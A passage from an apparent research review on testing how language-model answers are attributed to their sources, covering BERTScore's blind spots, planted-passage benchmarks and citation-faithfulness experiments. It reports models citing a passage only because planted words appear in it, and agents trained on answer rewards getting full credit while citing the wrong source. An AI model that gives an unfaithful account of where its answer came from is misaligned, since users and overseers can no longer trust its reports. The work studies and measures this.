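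| Scoring each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Leave-one-out does badly because any of the planted texts can usually produce the wrong answer without the others, so deleting one changes little. A removal test with *k* = 1 would not reveal this failure, because leave-one-out always scores highest on that test. Scoring each passage alone works well here, but it does badly when the wrong answer depends on two planted texts together. In one such test it found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

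Wang and colleagues also ranked passages by their embedding similarity to the answer. This method's precision on MuSiQue was 0.72, the same as ContextCite's, even though it uses no information about the model's behaviour. The planted text evidently resembles the answer it produces, which gives text similarity the kind of advantage that *DATE-LM* tries to remove.

For GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues replaced probabilities with the BLEU score between the original and regenerated answers. With three planted texts, TracLLM found 90% of the planted passages, and deleting its five choices reduced the rate of wrong answers from 75% to zero. With probabilities from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it found 86%. This is good evidence that comparing answers can locate a known source. But the test is easy for a similarity measure, because removing the planted text should usually change the answer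 completely. Wang and colleagues did not test BERTScore.

### How planted causes differ from ordinary ones

Researchers can be confident about a planted cause because the model would rarely give the resulting answer otherwise. Most answers that people want to trace are ones the model might give anyway. For example, Harrison's real age at the time of his first solo album may be in the model's memory as well as in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this overlap by measuring the answer's probability with no context. A test built on false answers largely avoids the problem.

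Planted causes also tend to be unusually strong. In *DATE-LM*, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the planted wrong answer to 44% of the new questions, but the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model did so for only 9%. Jiao and colleagues keep only questions that get the wrong answer every time, so their test leaves out cases where the corrupted examples had a weaker effect. An ordinary summary may draw a little on each of twenty sentences, with no single sentence that a method should find. Missing a decisive planted text is a good reason to distrust a method on similar cases, but finding it is weaker evidence that the method would work on such a summary.

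Knowing which inputs carry information about the label does not always reveal which ones the model used, even with artificial data. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on made-up data in which each example has 16 numbers and only four carry information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve uninformative numbers first, and removed numbers in that order. Accuracy held steady with retraining until they began removing the informative numbers, but it fell quickly without retraining, which they took as a failure of the ordinary removal test. However, all 16 numbers contain the same random noise, and a linear model can use the twelve uninformative ones to cancel it out. The original model probably did depend on those twelve, and if so, the ordinary removal test was right about the model.

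## Which changes in an answer BERTScore registers

Comparing answers can test an attribution only if the similarity score falls when an answer's content changes and stays high when only its wording changes. BERTScore averages the best match score for each token, so changing the age in "He was 25" affects one word's score, while rewording the sentence can affect every word's score.

Zhang and colleagues expected contextual embeddings to detect changes that word counting misses, such as changing "A because B" to "B because A". They found BERTScore more robust than other metrics on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead paraphrase detectors. Researchers have since looked for blind spots by editing texts in controlled ways and checking how the score changes. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) did this for metrics built on language models.

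### Small edits that change the content

*SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to score speech recognition, gives examples in which deleting a single "not" left BERTScore's F1 between 0.951 and 0.987, even when the deletion reversed the decision the text expressed.

Deleting "not" barely lowers the score because BERTScore averages over tokens. Every remaining token still has a nearly identical counterpart in the original, so precision is close to 1. Recall falls only because "not" gets partial credit for its similarity to the closest remaining token. In a ten-token sentence where that similarity is 0.6 and the other tokens match perfectly, recall is 0.96 and F1 is 0.98.

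BERTScore also barely registers some changes in numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.97 for two sentences that differ only in whether a company's revenue grew by 2% or 20%. It also reports that "Revenue increased by 4%." scores higher against the same sentence with 40% (0.9764) than with 3.56% (0.9639). The tokenizer splits "3.56" into three tokens, while "4" and "40" are one token each and match each other closely.

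Such a change lowers the score even less in a longer answer. The sentence with "4%" has six tokens, so a score of 0.9764 means a total shortfall of about 0.14 (6 × 0.0236). If the sentence were part of a 60-token answer that was otherwise unchanged, the same shortfall would give a score of about 0.998.

BERTScore partly registers how much a number has changed. Huang and colleagues made several versions of each sentence with different numbers, and checked whether the version with the closest number scored higher than the one with the furthest. With a standard BERT encoder, it did so 92% of the time for random changes and 83% of the time for changes made by rule, such as adding a decimal place or shifting a date. When they compared changes in two different sentences, the smaller change got the higher score only 67% of the time for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones, where guessing would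 give 50%. An encoder with extra training on financial documents did no better.

The 48% partly reflects how Huang and colleagues define a small change. They use the absolute difference, so going from 1,000 to 1,100 counts as a bigger change than going from 1 to 50. The size of a change often doesn't matter in an attribution test anyway, since 24 and 52 are both wrong ages for Harrison. But removal tests average over many questions, so it is a problem if the same kind of error lowers the score more in one sentence than in another.

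The optional weighting by word rarity (inverse document frequency, or idf) makes BERTScore more sensitive to some of these edits. Suppose "25" becomes "24" in "He was 25", the two numbers have a cosine similarity of 0.85, and the other words match perfectly. The unweighted score is 0.95. If "25" has a weight of 4 and the other words have weights of 0.5 each, the score falls to 1 − (4 × 0.15)/5 = 0.88. But the weighting makes the score less sensitive to the deletion of "not", because "not" is a common word.

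Training a metric on human judgments does not necessarily solve the problem either. *REBEAL* (2026) compared xCOMET, a trained translation metric that uses a reference, with a version that needs none. The gap between the two scores detected surface-visible corruptions well (AUROC 0.85 to 0.88) but detected swapped names barely better than chance (0.52). A translation model built on the same underlying network did distinguish the swapped names, which suggests that a metric could learn to.

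### Rewording and added detail

The opposite error is a low score for an answer that has the same meaning as the original. Suppose the original answer is "He was 25", and a researcher scores three new answers against it. The scores in this table are based on made-up cosines. Recall averages the cosines over the words of the original answer, and precision averages them over the words of the new one.

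| New answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was 24 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Harrison had turned 25 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| He was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The only answer with the wrong age scores highest. The third answer repeats everything in the original, so its recall is high, but eight of its eleven words have no good counterpart in the original, which lowers its precision. Reporting recall and precision separately would therefore help identify answers that only got longer, but it would not help with the paraphrase, where both are low.

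In a removal test, where lower scores are better, these errors can favor the wrong method. A method that deletes an irrelevant sentence and happens to make the model wordier gets 0.75, while one that deletes the sentence the age depends on gets a worse score, 0.94, if the model then guesses 24. BERTScore should do better when the model responds to the deletion by saying it doesn't know or writing about something else, because both the wording and the content change. Such cases may explain much of the large gap between attribution methods and random deletion in Pan and colleagues' results.

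### The score floor

Unrelated texts still score above zero. In *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, a user compares "who are you" with "look at the dogs" and gets an F1 of 0.875. The user's code was working correctly. Contextual embeddings tend to point in similar directions, so even poorly matched tokens can have a high cosine similarity.

Zhang and colleagues' optional rescaling is meant to make the scores easier to read. For each language and encoder, they paired random sentences from web pages a million times and took the average score as a baseline *b*. A raw score *s* then becomes

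$$\hat{s} = \frac{s-b}{1-b},$$

so an average random pair gets 0 and a perfect match still gets 1. The size of *b* can be worked out from the software's own documentation. On PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the same example texts have an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it, using the RoBERTa-large encoder. Solving for the baseline gives

$$b = \frac{s-\hat{s}}{1-\hat{s}} = \frac{0.959-0.759}{1-0.759} \approx 0.83.$$

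With that baseline, "who are you" and "look at the dogs" would still score about 0.26, because *b* is an average and some unrelated pairs score above it. Rescaling is also linear, so it cannot change which of two answers scores higher. If "He was 24" scores higher than a faithful paraphrase before rescaling, it still does afterward.

A baseline from random web sentences may be too low for texts of the same kind, because they tend to share vocabulary and structure. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) measured a baseline for written explanations of why a news sentence or social media post is or isn't propaganda. They paired each explanation with a random one in the same language and got an average BERTScore of 0.63 in English, using BERT-base, and 0.58 in Arabic, using AraBERT. The table compares these baselines with the scores of explanations written by a 7-billion-parameter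 Qwen model. The last column applies the rescaling formula with these baselines as *b*.

| Explanations | BERTScore | Floor | Above the floor | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no examples or training | 0.657 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| English, after fine-tuning | 0.718 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Arabic, after fine-tuning | 0.663 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The first score, 0.657, is only slightly above 0.63, so it is less impressive than it looks. The gap between the English and Arabic results after fine-tuning is also smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

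For an attribution test, a researcher could find a similar floor by scoring each original answer against the model's answers to other questions in the same dataset. A removal score near that floor would mean that the new answer is about as similar to the original as an answer to a different question.

### Scores from different papers

Pan and colleagues report an average BERTScore of 0.345 on TyDi QA after CAMAB's deletions, far below the 0.63 for random English explanations and the 0.83 for random sentences with RoBERTa-large. They don't name the encoder or mention any rescaling, so readers can't tell from the paper what 0.345 would be on another scale.

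Rescaling is the most likely explanation. If the scores come from RoBERTa-large and were rescaled, 0.345 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.89, and CAMAB's lead of 0.046 over SHAP on HotpotQA would be only about 0.008 before rescaling. The lead would be just as real, since rescaling stretches the noise by the same factor, but the size of a gap means little unless the scale is known.

Such low scores can have other causes. A different encoder could have a lower floor. *StateSwap* (2026), which alters a model's internal state and compares the new output with the old one, notes that extremely low scores may come from incoherent text. A change of language can also lower the score. In ProBel, the Qwen model without examples or training scored only 0.381 in Arabic, well below the floor of 0.58, because it wrote its explanations in English for every Arabic input.

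Even BERTScores from papers on the same task can be impossible to compare. Kmainasi and colleagues report a score of 0.751 for an earlier system's explanations and 0.718 for their own on the same English test set. They warn that the two studies used different encoders, so the scores don't show which explanations were closer to the references. The BERTScore software prints a code that records the encoder, the layer, the use of idf weighting, the software version and any rescaling. Publishing that code with the results would remove most of the ambiguity.

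### The score with nothing removed

A model that samples its answers may give a different one each time, even with the same prompt. If two runs on the full context have an average similarity of 0.80, a score of 0.75 after a deletion is a drop of 0.05, not 0.25. The researcher can measure this starting level by generating *m* new answers with nothing removed and *m* with the selected segments *E* removed, then comparing all of them with the original answer *R*:

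$$\text{effect}(E) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{sim}(R_i^{\text{full}},R)\;-\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{sim}(R_i^{\text{without }E},R).$$

With greedy decoding, the first average should be close to 1. With sampling, small changes in probability shift the averages, though BERTScore can make these shifts so small that they are hard to detect.

In the earlier example, deleting sentence B lowers the probability of "25" from 0.90 to 0.50. If a different age scores 0.94, as in the table above, and the wording never changes, the average BERTScore falls only from 0.994 to 0.970, even though the model gets the age wrong five times as often. If the model also rewords half of its answers harmlessly, and those answers score about 0.77, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11, more than four times the effect. It would then take about 170 answers with B and 170 without it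 for the effect to reach two standard errors. Counting how often the age is 25 would reveal the change with far fewer answers.

Pan and colleagues don't report a similarity score for answers regenerated from the full context. The closest substitute in their results is deleting one random sentence, which gave an average similarity between 0.72 and 0.80, depending on the dataset. Some of those deletions must have removed a sentence that mattered, but most sentences in a long context don't matter, so rewording probably explains much of the gap between these scores and 1.

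The missing baseline matters for comparisons between datasets or models, but not for comparing CAMAB with SHAP on the same questions, because both start from the same level. In separate experiments, Pan and colleagues found much lower BERTScores for SmolLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, than for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whichever attribution method they used. They suggest that the smaller model changes its answers a lot even when the deleted text is irrelevant. Regenerating its answers from the full context would show how much they vary without any deletion.

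### Other ways to compare two answers

Each of the main alternatives fixes some of these errors and introduces others.

| Measure | What it does better than BERTScore | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between embeddings of the whole answers | Depends less on word-by-word matches, so it may tolerate rewording | One number or "not" can get lost in a summary of the whole text |
| Entailment in both directions | Can catch negations and changed facts, and shows whether content was lost or added | Short answers need the question for context, and long ones may confuse the model |
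| A language model as judge | Can use the question and ignore harmless rewording | Costs more, and its verdict can vary with the prompt or from run to run |

*StateSwap* uses a length-adjusted cosine between whole responses, which it describes as a measure of overall consistency in meaning. It also uses BERTScore, which it describes as a measure of finer differences in wording and context. Neither description implies that the score will fall when a single fact changes.

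Two-way entailment requires the new answer to imply the original and the original to imply the new one. "He was 24" fails in both directions. The long answer about *Wonderwall Music* implies "He was 25", but "He was 25" doesn't imply the long answer, because it mentions no album. To find out whether the original claim survived a deletion, a researcher needs only the first direction. Requiring both would count every added detail as a change. The entailment model also has to be reliable on the texts in question, and Ding and colleagues' results show that it may not be.

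A language model can judge directly whether two answers agree. AER instead has language models write questions about one text, answer them from each text, and compare the answers. Lu and colleagues count four model calls for each new pair of texts. Their metric, SITAR, is a small model that needs only one pass and was trained partly on language models' judgments of how serious an error is. In one example, the original text forbids sending a draft to a client before the speaker approves it. SITAR gives a distortion score of 0.03 when the only change is a repeated "I" and 0.76 when the new text allows the draft to be sent.

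BERTScore often misses that distinction, but the evidence for SITAR comes from speech transcripts, which mostly repeat the original words. That evidence may not apply to answers a model writes from scratch. Lu and colleagues also used SITAR's own predictions to choose 30 of 35 texts for their controlled test, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

AER and SITAR are both meant to measure changes in meaning, and they ranked seven speech recognition systems almost identically on two datasets, with correlations of 1.00 and 0.96. On a third dataset, the correlation was −0.11. Lu and colleagues had no target scores for those transcripts, so we can't tell from this comparison which ranking was better.

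A researcher may not need a general similarity measure for short factual answers. The answer to the question about Harrison is an age, so a program can extract the number from each answer and check whether it is still 25. This check ignores rewording and extra detail but catches a change to 24. A similar check is much harder to write for a summary, because nobody has specified in advance which facts count.

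## Whether the answer reveals which source produced it

Removal tests could point to the wrong source even with a similarity measure that ignored every change of wording and caught every change of content. These tests infer a source from a change in the answer, but a model can give the same answer after the text it used is removed, and it can stop answering after the removal of a sentence that contained no part of the answer.

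### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose the model can't give Harrison's age without a search, and the search returns two sentences that state it. E is "Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out", and G is "At 25, Harrison released his first solo album". The model takes the number from E.

| Sentences left in the prompt | Answer | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| E and G | 25 | 1 |
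| G | 25 | 1 |
| E | 25 | 1 |
| Neither | I don't know | 0 |

Deleting E alone does not change the answer, so E gets the same score as an irrelevant sentence. Deleting both E and G shows that the model needed at least one of them. But the answers in the table would be the same if the model had taken the number from G and would have used E only if G were missing, so comparing answers after removals cannot show which source the model used.

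Twenty passages make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so instead of removing every combination, a researcher would normally group the passages by the facts they state and remove one group at a time.

To find out which sentence the model used, the researcher has to make the two sentences lead to different answers. Write *P*(E) for the probability, before seeing the answer, that the model takes the age from E. Bayes' rule gives

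$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{answer})}{P(G \mid \text{answer})} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid E)}{P(\text{answer} \mid G)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(G)}.$$

When both sentences say 25, the first ratio on the right is about 1, so the answer doesn't help identify which one the model used. Suppose the researcher changes the number in E to 31. If the model writes "31" 95% of the time when it relies on E and 1% of the time when it relies on G, an answer of "31" multiplies the odds in favour of E by 95. But the edited prompt contains a contradiction, and the model may handle it in a way that the original prompt never required, such as by using the number from whichever passage comes last.

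In the logs of AI agents, a value from one step often reappears in later ones. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that traces an agent's action back to earlier steps. In one customer-service log, the ZIP code 77242 first appeared in a tool's output at step 12, and the agent reused it at step 17. The method traced the ZIP code in a later address change to step 17, which counted as an error because the annotators had marked step 12. Choosing a later mention of the same information accounted for 73.3% of the method's errors on questions about where a value came from. Some of these choices may have identified the cause correctly. In this log, for example, the agent could have copied the ZIP code from step 17.

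### A fact the model already knows

A fact in the model's memory works like another copy in the prompt, except that the researcher can't delete it. Running the model with no context shows whether memory would have been enough, but the model may still have worked out the age from A and B when they were in the prompt. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that a model can write identical text whether it takes the information from a document or from memory.

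To rule out memory, the researcher could replace Harrison with a fictional musician who was born on 3 March 1951 and released a first album in June 1983. The model can't have memorised this musician's age, so if it answers "32", it almost certainly used the two dates. Deleting either date should then change the answer. But the result may not apply to real musicians, because the model may rely less on the dates when it has memorised the answer.

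Another option is to keep Harrison's name and change his birth year to 1940. An answer of "28" would indicate that the model used the altered date, and "25" that it relied on memory. As with E and G, the edit creates a new conflict, this time between the prompt and the model's memory.

### A deletion that makes the model decline to answer

Suppose the prompt begins "These notes are about George Harrison", and every later sentence just says "he". If a researcher deletes the opening sentence, the model replies that it can't tell who the notes describe. A perfect similarity measure would show a complete change, just as it would if the researcher had deleted the birth date instead.

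The test correctly measures the effect of deleting the opening sentence, since the answer did depend on it. But that sentence contains no part of the calculation, so checking it wouldn't help a developer find the cause of a wrong age. A sentence that supplies a date gets the same score as one that identifies whose date it is.

Models often decline to answer when the prompt gives them that option. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. Their baseline model gave that reply on 17% to 37% of questions, depending on the dataset, with all five retrieved passages in place. A search agent trained from the same model declined on 52% of the questions in one dataset. A removal test on two such models could give different results partly because one declines more readily.

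Some tests give a model credit for refusing to answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses a faithfulness metric that removes important keywords from the input and checks whether the model identifies the remaining information as insufficient. A model that guesses scores lower on this part of the metric than one that declines to answer, even if both relied on the same keywords.

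Researchers can reduce the problem by recording refusals separately from changed answers and by editing sentences instead of deleting them. For example, moving the birth year back three years should raise the age by three, while rewording the opening sentence should have no effect.

| Design | Two passages state the fact | The model knows the fact | A deletion causes a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
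| Remove groups | Shows that the group matters, but not which passage the model used | Doesn't help, because memory remains | Doesn't help |
| Use invented facts | Can separate the passages if each has a different value | Rules out memory | Can show which sentence supplied the value, if the researcher edits it instead of deleting it |
| Run with no context | Doesn't help | Shows whether memory would have been enough | Shows how often the model declines with nothing to read |

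### Planting words to test citations

The same problem arises in the many systems that ask the model to cite its own sources, because the model can write the same answer and cite a different passage.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) define a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those the system retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it. This definition is narrower than faithfulness for attributions in general because it requires support. If the model misread a sentence, an attribution to that sentence can be right about the cause of the claim, but a citation of it is not faithful by this definition.

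Wallat and colleagues then give two conditions that every faithful citation should meet. One is that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach its statement by another route, such as a second document or memory. An unchanged answer is therefore compatible with a faithful citation. They consider this condition too hard to test without a better understanding of the model's internals. The other is that adding irrelevant documents should not affect the citations as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this one as follows:

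1. Have Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give grounded answers, answer a question from five retrieved passages and cite them.
2. Copy a phrase that has a citation, typically about four tokens long, to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. Keep the cases in which the phrase reappears in the answer, and count how often the model now cites the altered passage for it.

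When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. Wallat and colleagues then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

| Passage that received the phrase | Reruns | Phrase reappeared | Altered passage cited | Rate |
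|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Passage cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The 57% in the paper's summary is therefore the highest rate at which the model cited an altered passage in any condition. Ordinary passages don't have phrases copied into them from the model's answer, so the experiment doesn't estimate how many of the model's everyday citations are unfaithful.

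Copying the phrase into a relevant passage could also have made that passage real evidence. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited an altered passage and gave it that passage alone. The model produced the original statement 14% to 21% of the time, compared with 30% to 43% when it had one or all of the passages it originally cited. They conclude that most altered passages do not contain the claim. But the highest figure, 21%, comes from the relevant passages behind the 57% result, where the model produced the statement only 37% of the time when given a single originally cited passage. Some of those altered passages may have been informative, or the model may have answered from memory. A run with no passages would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

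The experiment is good evidence that Command-R+ sometimes cites a passage because it contains the right words. It is weaker evidence of post-rationalization in the strict sense, where the model answers from memory and then looks for a source. In the *Rocky* example, the model could have read the actor's name in the two original passages and then added a third citation.

### A controlled reproduction

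Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence into another passage. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

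They also added a control. The model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the copied words, so they subtract the rate at which that happens:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words not planted}).$$

In their main condition, they plant the words in a passage that the original answer did not cite. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and greedy decoding then reproduces the original answer, so the second term is zero. For random passages, they had to measure the second term, and the model cited the passage in 17 of 7,625 runs.

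The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, the model cited such a passage somewhere in its answer in all 69 cases before planting and in 58 (84%) afterward, so the attributable rate is about −16 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the rate was +13 points.

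In the main condition, the baseline model's attributable rates were 14.0% on NQ, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, all of which use Wikipedia. Pooling the three gives 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight than to Khan and Bhuyan's "one in seven". On RAGTruth, which uses other web pages, the rate was 2.9%. RAGTruth's answers are also longer, so it is unclear whether the type of source explains the difference.

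Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the altered one, since the planting put words from the claim into it. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often these citations were reasonable.

### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers against references and rewards correct ones. If good answers required good use of sources, this training might have made citations more faithful as a side effect.

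| Dataset | Baseline model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved measurably. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's increase of 3.0 points on RAGTruth. This is probably because the reward never depends on the citations, so an agent gets full credit for a correct answer that cites the wrong source.

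The experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so a smaller improvement could have gone undetected. The agents had learned to run their own searches over several turns, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages and asked for an answer straight away. The results might differ if the agents could search as they did in training.

### Why the two studies differ

Several differences between the studies probably contributed to the drop from 57% to about 14%. The new control was not one of them, because there was nothing to subtract in the condition that produced the 14%.

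Some of the gap comes from how the two studies count reruns. Wallat and colleagues leave out reruns in which the phrase did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan count every run. Dividing the 273 citations by all 702 reruns lowers the 57% to 39%.

The citation format may explain much of the rest. Command-R+ can cite several passages for one short phrase, so it can cite an altered passage alongside the original. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. The results for random passages fit this explanation. Command-R+ cited them 12% of the time and Qwen 10.8% on NQ, so nearly all of the disagreement concerns passages on the right topic. A model that cites more passages would be more likely to include those.

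The models also differ in size and training, and the two studies chose the copied words differently. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Each figure applies to one system under one set of instructions and is not a general rate for language models.

### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss studied which internal computations lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied the results of individual computations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much the model's tendency to start a citation changed.

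One important signal was a name shared by the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation as it wrote the answer was not among the most decisive influences. Van Dort and Heuss take this to mean that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer.

They also restored more than 90% of missing citations by multiplying the output of the relevant components by 1.2, with a negligible effect on whether the answer was correct. This is fairly direct evidence that the answer and the citation can vary separately. However, they studied one small model, mostly with a single document in the prompt, and did not trace how it produces answers, so they couldn't establish how much that process overlaps with the one that produces citations.

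### Good answers with poor sources

Researchers could use answer quality as a rough check on attribution if better answers went with better attributions. But Krishna, Roy and Iyyer found in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) that their system's long answers scored about as well when they replaced the retrieved passages with random ones. Either the system made little use of the passages or the score didn't reflect the difference they made. In both cases, a good score was weak evidence about the sources.

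Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that shorten retrieved text before the model reads it. One of them writes a summary, which the model then cites. Mody used an entailment model to judge citation precision, roughly the share of citations that help to support their statements. Precision was 0.86 when Mody checked the citations against the summaries and 0.12 when Mody traced them back to the original passages.

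The gap doesn't mean that the original passages failed to support most of the answers. The summaries don't link to their sources, so Mody searched automatically for matching sentences, considering ten candidates for each part of a summary and requiring a single sentence to imply the whole part. On average, the search found a match for only 41% of the parts, and every part without a match counted against the citations. A second entailment model gave a similar gap on 100 questions (0.78 versus 0.13), but nobody has calibrated either model against human judgments on this task.

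Mody's results for methods that keep the original wording don't depend on that search. These are for the ASQA questions:

| Text given to the model | Share of text kept | Answer match | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything retrieved | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Selected sentences | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Selected sentences | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Selected sentences | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
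| Selected sentences | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Top-ranked text from a reranker | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

As the selection of sentences shrinks, the share of answers that match the expected ones falls to less than half its full-text level, while citation precision changes much less. With the reranker, citations improve even though the answers get worse. Precision here measures whether the cited text supports the answer, so the table can't show whether the model used that text.

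*MEGAMEM* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system for very large document collections that first generates an answer and then runs an attribution step to pick out which of the loaded documents support it. Removing that step raises the average number of reported documents from 2.31 to 5.00 but leaves the answer score at 82.26, because the step runs after the answer is final. Any measure computed only from the answer will give the same score to both lists of sources, and to a list chosen at random.

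Shortening the list of reported documents doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In a separate comparison, the attribution step lowered the share of reported documents that were invalid or unsupported only from 0.774 to 0.760. The previous leader on the same benchmark had a much lower answer score, 68.22, but only 0.470 of its reported documents were invalid. Choosing between the two systems by answer quality would therefore have favored the one with worse sources.

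Producing the same output as another model is not a reliable sign of good attribution either. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues used small models to trace the actions of an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B to their sources, and measured how often each would have taken the same action as the agent. Attribution quality did not rise steadily with agreement. Two Granite models agreed with the agent much less often than a second copy of Qwen3.5-9B did, yet they ranked the correct source higher. The comparison covers only five models, and "correct" means the step that annotators marked in the visible log, which may differ from the step that influenced the agent.

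### Useful explanations and faithful ones

Dhaini and colleagues asked a related question about written explanations. Before each test question, they gave four language models six worked examples, each with an explanation, and measured how accurately the models answered. The explanations came from the model under test, from another model or, for two of the six benchmarks, from people.

Choosing the model's most faithful explanations instead of random ones raised accuracy by only about 0.01 on average with either of two faithfulness metrics. Choosing the least faithful lowered it by 0.035 with the first metric and 0.041 with the second. These averages suggest a weak link between faithfulness and usefulness, but the 0.041 drop comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of maths problems where accuracy fell by 0.383. Averaged over the other five benchmarks, the least faithful explanations by the second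 metric raised accuracy by about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the most faithful.

Explanations from another model were often the most useful. On a test of recognising sarcasm, average accuracy was 0.814 with explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.556 with the models' own. Explanations by o3-mini can't be reports of how a Llama or Mistral model reached its answer, so they must have helped for some other reason, perhaps by showing how to approach the task.

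The small effect of faithfulness should be interpreted cautiously, for two reasons. The two metrics gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations, so either at least one of them is often wrong or they measure different things. Dhaini and colleagues also chose examples that the model had originally got wrong, then had it explain the correct answer. Because the model had not given that answer, it is hard to say what the explanations would be faithful to.

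### What answer quality can test

People who evaluate attributions by answer quality can reasonably reply that they are testing whether the selected text is enough for the model to do the task. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model relied on the same text when it first answered.

In Song and colleagues' tests with a store of 10 million tokens, giving the model all the detailed evidence took an average of 6,532 tokens per question and produced 88.0% correct answers. Their selection took 2,049 tokens and produced 86.5%, while short summaries alone took 1,013 tokens and produced 21.0%. The comparison used 100 questions, and the figure for the full evidence is an estimate from an earlier run, so the 1.5-point difference could easily be noise. The much larger drop with summaries alone shows that answer quality can be used to detect when a selection leaves out something the model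 needs.

Even with a no-context baseline, answer quality can't show which source produced an earlier answer. Suppose sentence B wrongly dates the album to November 1969, and the model calculates an age of 26 from sentences A and B even though sentence E correctly gives 25. A selection containing only E would lead the model to the right age and score well on answer quality, but a developer who used that selection to find the mistake would not look at B.

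## Whether agreement between measures counts as validation

Researchers rarely know the true source of an answer, so they often defend one imperfect measure by showing that it agrees with another. Pan and colleagues scored attribution methods with both BERTScore and the log-probability drop. With a budget of 40 calls, their results contain 54 pairwise comparisons between CAMAB, SHAP and ContextCite, across two models, three datasets and three values of *k*. The same method scores better on both metrics in 49 comparisons, and different methods do in four. In the remaining one, the two methods tie on the log-probability drop.

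Agreement between two metrics strongly supports both only if they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Two thermometers beside the same radiator will agree, but both will overstate the temperature of a cold room.

### Attributions made with different measures

Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how much the choice of measure matters. Their framework, MExGen, scores the sentences of a text, splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and scores the text again. It can compute the scores by leave-one-out or by either of two methods that delete several units together:

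- C-LIME deletes small random sets of units, at most two or three at a time, and fits a linear model to the results.
- L-SHAP averages the effect of deleting a unit over cases in which some of its neighbours are also missing.

All three methods need a scalarizer to turn the model's output into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried six, made a set of attributions with each, and measured how similarly the sets ranked the parts of each text. The table gives the average Spearman rank correlations between the sets. The XSUM results are for C-LIME attributions of one-sentence news summaries by DistilBART, a small model. The SQuAD results are for L-SHAP attributions of Flan-T5-Large's answers to reading-comprehension questions.

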